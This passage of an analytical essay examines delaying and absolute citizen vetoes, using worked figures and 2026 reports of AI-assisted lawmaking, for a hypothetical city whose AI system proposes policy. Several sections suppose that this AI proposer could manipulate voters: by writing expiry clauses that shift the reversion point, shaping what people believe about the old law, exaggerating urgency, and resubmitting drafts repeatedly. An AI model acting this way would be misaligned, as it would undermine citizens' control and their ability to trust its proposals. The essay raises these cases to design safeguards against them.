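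Whether a delaying veto gives voters any control over a policy's content depends on how much the proposer loses by waiting. Suppose the AI system is certain to get 3 francs once the delay is over. If the median voter says No, she has the old charge for a while, 0.20 from her ideal, and then 3 francs for ever, 0.80 from her ideal. She will accept any charge that is no worse for her than this sequence. Let *s* be the cost of the delay as a share of the cost of losing the policy permanently. If her dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance and she also discounts at 4 per cent, the highest charge she accepts is

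$$2.20 + 0.20\,s + 0.80\,(1-s) = 3 - 0.60\,s$$

| Length of the delay | Share of the permanent loss (*s*) | Highest charge that passes at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 2.98 |
| 2 years | 8% | 2.95 |
| 5 years | 18% | 2.89 |
| 10 years | 32% | 2.81 |
| Absolute veto | 100% | 2.40 |

An absolute veto lowers the charge by 60 centimes, while a one-year delay lowers it by about two. A delaying veto does the city little harm for the same reason that it gives voters little power. But for a policy that matters only this year, *s* is 100 per cent and the delay is as effective as an absolute veto.

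Philip Pettit, whose account of citizens as editors appeared earlier, would probably say that a delay is not enough. In his view people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will, so a slave whose master never uses the whip is still unfree. *On the People's Terms* (2012) argues that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it, their control has a real effect, and that control doesn't depend on the government's willingness to go along. A veto that runs out after a year fails the last condition, because from then on the AI system decides what citizens pay and they can only hope it treats them well.

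Pettit doesn't want every objection to succeed, because an absolute veto for a small group would leave everyone else at that group's mercy. He might accept a delay that ended in a hearing before a court or an ombudsman, where the proposer could lose, but not one that ended automatically in the proposer's victory.

The best case for delay is that the proposer is often not certain to win in the end, as the British record shows, whereas the calculation assumes that the AI system will. During a delay the proposer has to defend the policy again in public, opponents can organise, and the people who must pass it a second time may change their minds, as they did over assisted dying. If there is an election, voters can replace them.

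These possibilities matter much more than the length of the delay. Suppose the city council has to confirm a rejected tariff after a year, elections take place every five years, and a newly elected council is as likely to drop the tariff as to confirm it. The chance of an election within the year is one in five, so the tariff has a 10 per cent chance of being dropped. The highest charge that passes at once then falls from 2.98 to 2.92 francs. If the rule guaranteed an election within the year, that charge would fall to 2.69 francs. The Parliament Acts do not guarantee an election. As the Institute for Government notes, an election between the two sessions has no formal effect on the procedure, and a government that starts early can override the Lords well before it faces voters. The French constitution of 1791, by contrast, required two elections.

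Who overrides whom also matters. The Commons can override the Lords because voters elected the Commons. In 1918 a conference chaired by Lord Bryce held that a second chamber should delay a bill only long enough for the nation to express its opinion on it. After a referendum, the nation has already expressed it. If the AI system or an appointed council can then wait a year and go ahead, the less democratic side makes the final decision, so the argument that supports the rule at Westminster counts against it here. It would count less if turnout had been 15 per cent, or if the majority had voted to keep a cheap tariff that leaves the village downstream without water.

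Finally, a citizen veto that only delays is much less worrying if citizens can start a repeal vote afterwards. They would pay 3 francs only until they had collected the signatures and won the vote, and the AI system would have to take that into account when it wrote the first draft. That may be all the control they need over a tariff, but a repeal would come too late for a dam, so the city should let voters refuse a dam for as long as they like.

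## Applying these rules to policy drafted by AI

By late 2026 several governments were using AI to help write laws, with people choosing the policy and revising the text. None of them seems to have let an AI system decide what to propose, as the fictional city does with its water charge. Such AI-authored policy remains hypothetical, so any prediction about how an AI proposer would behave has to be inferred from human proposers and from theory.

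### How governments used AI to draft law in 2026

The Canadian province of Alberta has a finished law that AI helped to draft. Castanet's *Alberta minister reportedly putting together first AI-generated legislation in Canada* reports that the minister Dale Nally announced a plan to use AI to develop an act defining "Alberta Whisky". When he introduced the bill on 31 March 2026, he described a smaller role for AI. Global News' *Alberta government tables legislation to designate official Alberta whisky label* (2026) reports that AI had analysed data and supplied "building blocks", and that he didn't expect to let it write laws unfettered. *Distilled Law, Part 1*, by the law firm Fasken, explains that the act took effect on 21 May and that officials and government lawyers remained responsible for every review and approval.

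Bowyer (2026), who works for a member of Alberta's legislature, reports in the opinion piece *Why Alberta’s AI-drafted Whisky Act is a stroke of genius* that a recall petition accused the minister of advancing AI-generated legislation without public consultation. Fasken dates the start of public consultation to 2025, so the accusation looks mistaken. But the accusation suggests some voters will object to a law because AI helped write it, whatever the law contains.

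The United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office in 2025 to draft, review and update laws with AI. The system was still under development on 20 November 2026, when Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported that the government hoped to open it to officials and lawmakers the next year and to issue laws up to 70 per cent faster. The system would look for gaps in the law and suggest drafts, which specialists would review. A government white paper describes AI as an assistant to legislators and leaves every critical decision to people, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). This project comes closest of these to AI-authored policy, because the system would help decide which laws need changing. But Emirati citizens don't vote on laws, so the project won't show how a citizen veto works with an AI proposer.

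The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft text for new regulations, according to the news organisation ProPublica, cited by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, reports that the Department of Education is experimenting with similar tools and that Virginia's governor told all state agencies to use one in an effort to cut regulation by a third. McQue adds that no regulation requires a human to draft a law.

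A Republican congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. Many AI-drafted texts go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. In *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, Stan (2026) recounts that Politico's Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials about the office in August. Someone who had advised the office on AI said it spent longer fixing AI drafts than it would have spent writing the bills from scratch. That is one anonymous adviser's impression, and nobody seems to have measured the time.

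### Which parts of a delay AI could shorten

After voters reject a proposal, somebody has to find out why, write a new draft and check it. Suppose this takes 12 months, consultation and debate take another 30, and the campaign and vote take 12 more, for a total of 54 months. These figures are invented, but they are close to those for the Swiss identity law.

| Stage | Without AI | Drafting cut by 90% | Consultation and debate also cut to 6 months |
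|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the reasons, drafting and checking | 12 months | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Consultation and debate | 30 months | 30 | 6 |
| Campaign and vote | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 54 months | 43.2 | 19.2 |
| Cost, if the policy is worth 100 a year | 405 | 329 | 152 |

At the table's discount rate of 4 per cent, faster drafting alone removes less than a fifth of the cost. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that AI speeds up the checks as much as the writing. If checking takes six of the first 12 months and AI speeds up only the other six, the policy returns after about 49 months. If errors in the AI draft also make the checks take twice as long, it returns after about 55 months, no sooner than before.

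Some errors are hard to remove because a sentence can mean two things. Randy Goebel, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who has used AI to write mock legislation, told Castanet that 40 per cent of the errors come from the ambiguity of ordinary language. If a draft tariff gives a rebate to "each household", deciding whether three students sharing a flat are one household or three is a policy decision that a proofreader can't make.

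AI can also help with the checks. Stokel-Walker describes how a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool that found mistakes in draft gambling legislation. The mistakes let online casinos avoid taxes, which cost the state about 2 million euros a month.

Consultation is the longest stage in the example, and AI has already shortened one part of it. During a review of the water industry, the British government used an AI tool to sort more than 50,000 responses by theme. By its own account, this took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. But people still need time to notice a proposal, work out how it affects them and write a response, and political parties need time to negotiate. Years of research and consultation often come before drafting, as Yukon's government told Castanet.

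AI could also lengthen this stage. A tool already helps people in Britain object to planning applications, and a foreign government could send thousands of plausible submissions. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggested to Stokel-Walker that each citizen be allowed only one response. That would limit the number of responses, but it would also require everyone to prove who they are.

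A 70 per cent cut, the Emirati target, would reduce the 54 months to about 16. If the campaign and vote still took 12 months, everything else would have to be done in four months instead of 42.

In the last column, 18 of the 19 months are mostly time for citizens to read the draft, argue about it, collect signatures and vote. The city could shorten these stages further only by giving people less time to decide whether they want the policy.

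### Whether AI turns a lost policy into a delayed one

If redrafts cost almost nothing, perhaps rejecting a good policy will no longer mean losing it. This would save much more than faster drafting alone. Suppose half of all rejected policies return after 54 months and the rest never do. A rejection then costs about 1,452 on average. Faster drafting alone reduces this to 1,415. If cheap drafts also raised the share of policies that return to 80 per cent, the cost would fall to 763.

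That depends on whether policies disappear because nobody has time to write a new version. This may be true in a small town. Monique Priestley, a legislator in Vermont, told McQue that many state legislators have no paid staff, and that AI tools help her follow more bills and develop her own. Congress, however, has plenty of drafts. The House drafting office prepared 30,494 bills in 2023 and 2024, according to Stan, and members introduced only 10,564. A policy rejected there is more likely to lack supporters than to lack a draft.

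Redrafting with AI takes little work, so a new draft could also answer voters' stated objections. If they rejected the 3-franc tariff because it would hurt poor families, the city's AI system could add a rebate the same afternoon and calculate what it would cost everybody else. But a No vote doesn't record voters' reasons, and the system may be given the wrong ones. Priestley worries that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is a problem when legislators want support for something they already want to pass. If a council believed voters had only misunderstood the tariff, the system might improve the leaflet explaining it and leave the tariff unchanged.

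Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warns that relying on language models may make new laws resemble old ones, because the models are trained on existing laws. That matters little if voters want a familiar rebate, but more if the solution is something no other city has tried.

The city can deal with part of this by surveying voters about their reasons soon after the vote and publishing the results before anyone redrafts the proposal. Everyone could then compare the new draft with those reasons.

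### Cheap resubmission and accurate predictions

When redrafting takes little effort, it is also easier to keep asking until voters say Yes. Oregon's school boards did this without AI, often resubmitting the same budget. But writing and defending another version used to take some effort, and an AI proposer could do it every week. The solution is to limit the number of votes, since a draft has no effect until it goes to a vote. If the city allows one vote a year, an AI proposer gets one attempt a year, just as a clerk would, however many drafts it writes.

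AI drafting helps a proposer choose what to propose, especially if the AI can predict how people will vote. Proposers who control the agenda already ask for as much as they expect voters to accept, but uncertainty about turnout makes them careful. In the earlier example, the median among those who vote can be anywhere between 80 and 120. The table compares a proposer who knows only this range with one who knows the exact figure before each vote.

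| Reversion point | Average budget if the proposer knows only the range | Average budget if it knows the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 200 |
| 40 | 120 | 160 |
| 60 | 105 | 140 |
| 80 | 100 | 120 |

If predictions were exact, the city would lose no policies and face no delays, but the median voter would gain nothing from any policy she approved.

Real predictions would be less accurate. FiscalNote already sells forecasts of whether bills will pass, according to McQue, but legislators vote in public and often vote the same way for years. Referendum voters are harder to predict because they have a secret ballot and may not decide whether to vote until the last day.

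Accurate prediction is dangerous only when the AI system's aim differs from the voters'. If its task were to find the budget that the median voter likes best, better predictions would bring its proposal closer to 100.

A milder reversion point gives more protection as predictions improve. Raising the reversion point from 40 to 80 lowers the average budget by 20 if the proposer knows only the range, but by 40 if the proposer knows the median. Opponents rarely write their own proposals, partly because of the cost of drafting them. AI may also weaken the proposer's monopoly by reducing that cost. This helps opponents only if the law lets them put an alternative on the ballot, as it does in the canton of Bern, and they still have to collect the signatures.

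### When voters can't judge a redraft

A proposer with many drafts to choose from may find it harder to win voters' trust. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who sees a set of workable policies and offers one to a voter. The voter knows what such policies are worth on average, but she may be unable to judge the one on offer. In that case she has to consider why the proposer picked it.

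The example has eight workable policies. Each has a randomly drawn value *x*, which averages 1 but can be much higher. The policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the voter, and the old law is worth zero to both. Any policy with *x* below 2 is therefore good for both sides, and 86 per cent of policies are. The voter has a one in four chance of being able to judge the proposal, and the proposer doesn't know whether she can.

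She would lose on average if she approved every proposal she couldn't judge, because the proposer would so often pick a policy with a high *x*. Rejecting them all would also be a mistake, because a harmful policy could then never pass and the proposer would offer good ones whenever it had any. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, she approves about 17 per cent of the proposals she can't judge. The proposer offers a policy that is good for both sides 84 per cent of the time, yet only 34 per cent of proposals pass.

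The problem gets worse when the proposer has more policies to choose from. A voter who can never judge a proposal approves it if the proposer had three options, but rejects it if there were four. In the main example, as the number of policies grows without limit, almost every proposal is good for both sides, but the share that passes falls to 25 per cent. Ali and colleagues also examine a proposer who searches for policies over time. In one case, doubling the search speed leaves the proposer 44 per cent worse off and the voter 35 per cent worse off. The faster proposer can pass over modest improvements and wait for something it likes better, so the voter trusts it less.

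The paper isn't about AI, but an AI system that can write a thousand workable tariffs resembles a proposer with a very large set of policies to choose from. If the comparison holds, AI drafting could cause voters to reject more good policies. But real voters know more than the model assumes. Its single voter knows nothing about the contents of a proposal she can't judge, whereas a ballot can state that water will cost 3 francs. Voters can also follow a party or newspaper they trust. The rejection of good policies is therefore more likely to be a problem for a 200-page energy law than for a water charge.

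Making proposals easier to judge helps both the proposer and the voter. If the chance that the voter can judge a proposal rises from a quarter to a half, the share that passes doubles to about two thirds, because more of the good proposals pass even though the proposals are no better than before. A proposer in this position has a reason to pay for independent explanations of its own drafts.

If the city uses AI to write those explanations, it should check them. The Congressional Research Service found that under 3 per cent of 3,000 AI-written bill summaries met its accuracy standards, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. The Service's standards may be stricter than voters need, but a single wrong figure could still mislead voters if it's the one they care about most.

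Offering several drafts works less reliably here than it did for the water charge, where the voter could see what each option contained. If she can't judge the options, the proposer can offer one good policy beside several that suit only itself. With eight workable policies, a menu of two lowers the share of votes that end in approval from about a third to a quarter. When the set of workable policies is very large, a voter who can't judge the options will accept one only if the menu includes at least 37 per cent of the set, or about 370 of a thousand tariffs.

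Giving up the choice altogether works better. If a lottery picked one of the eight policies, the proposer's average gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the voter's from 0.10 to 1.03. The city could hold such a lottery among its AI system's drafts, but only if the system couldn't choose which drafts to enter. If the proposer could commit to offering only policies that benefit both sides, it would gain 1.47 on average and the voter would gain 0.53.

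An AI system might be easier to bind than a politician. The city could publish the system's instructions and let outsiders run the same system on test cases to see which tariffs it picks. This is speculative, because a system that behaved well in tests might still choose differently in a real vote. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who advises on AI, told McQue that nobody can hold an AI to account because it can't explain why it chose its words.

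### Who should control the reversion rule

The city has four main choices to make before its AI system drafts anything. All the evidence on citizen vetoes comes from cases with human proposers, so the last column separates that evidence from what the city would have to assume about AI.

| Choice | Suggested rule | Human evidence | Inference about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reversion point? | Voters, in a separate vote before any draft exists | Oregon boards proposed more when a No threatened to close schools | An AI proposer would use a harsh reversion point in the same way |
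| May the AI propose changes to it? | No, but it may report a fault | The House of Commons used its override of the Lords to shorten the Lords' delay | A system with a fixed aim might propose changes that made this aim easier to reach |
| How many redrafts may it submit? | One a year under an old-law rule, with longer waits for unchanged drafts | Oregon boards resubmitted almost the same budgets | Lower costs would lead to more attempts |
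| What happens in an emergency? | The council may bring a law into force before the vote, with an end date | The Swiss parliament overused its urgency powers before 1949 | An AI proposer would have the same reason to exaggerate urgency |

Voters should set the reversion point because the council may have the same aims as the AI system it runs. If voters reject a new reversion rule, the existing one stays. They should vote before the AI system writes its first draft, since people who already know which policy is at stake will choose the rule that helps their side.

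A ban on proposing changes to the reversion rule is hard to write because an ordinary draft can change the reversion point. Suppose the old charge of 2 francs is in force and the system proposes 2.20, the median voter's ideal, in a law that expires after two years with no replacement. If she looks only at the price, she votes Yes. Two years later, a No vote would leave the city with no water charge, so the system can win approval for a charge of 4.40 francs instead of 2.40. The city should therefore treat any expiry clause as a change to the reversion rule unless the old charge returns when the new one ends.

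The system could also influence what people believe about the reversion point. The planned Emirati system would track the effects of existing laws as well as suggest new drafts, according to Al Bayan. If the city's system did both, voters would learn how badly the old tariff was working from the same system that drafted its replacement. The independent committee that estimates the cost of a No should therefore use different software, or at least have access to the raw figures.

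A drawback of the ban is that an AI system that follows the city's finances may be the first to detect that a reversion rule has become outdated, as Oregon's tax bases from 1916 did. The system could publish its findings and leave it to the council or a citizens' petition to propose a change. Any change voters approved would apply only to later drafts.

Limits on redrafts have to protect both voters and the people who check the drafts. The House drafting office has more lawyers than a few years ago, but their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent, according to Stan, and AI drafts now add to their work. A five-member city committee couldn't read a new tariff every morning. The city could limit itself to one draft at a time, and accept it only after a named official has read it and taken responsibility for it.

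Fast drafting helps most in emergencies. If a law takes effect before the vote, consultation and the campaign no longer delay it, so most of the wait is drafting and checking. In a dry June, writing a hose ban in a day instead of three months may save the reservoir. But there is also less time to find errors, so a lawyer should read even an urgent draft before it takes effect.

Easier drafting could also reduce the need for emergency powers. In a wet year, with no deadline, the AI system could write plans for a drought or a burst water main, and citizens could accept or reject each one before anybody needed it.
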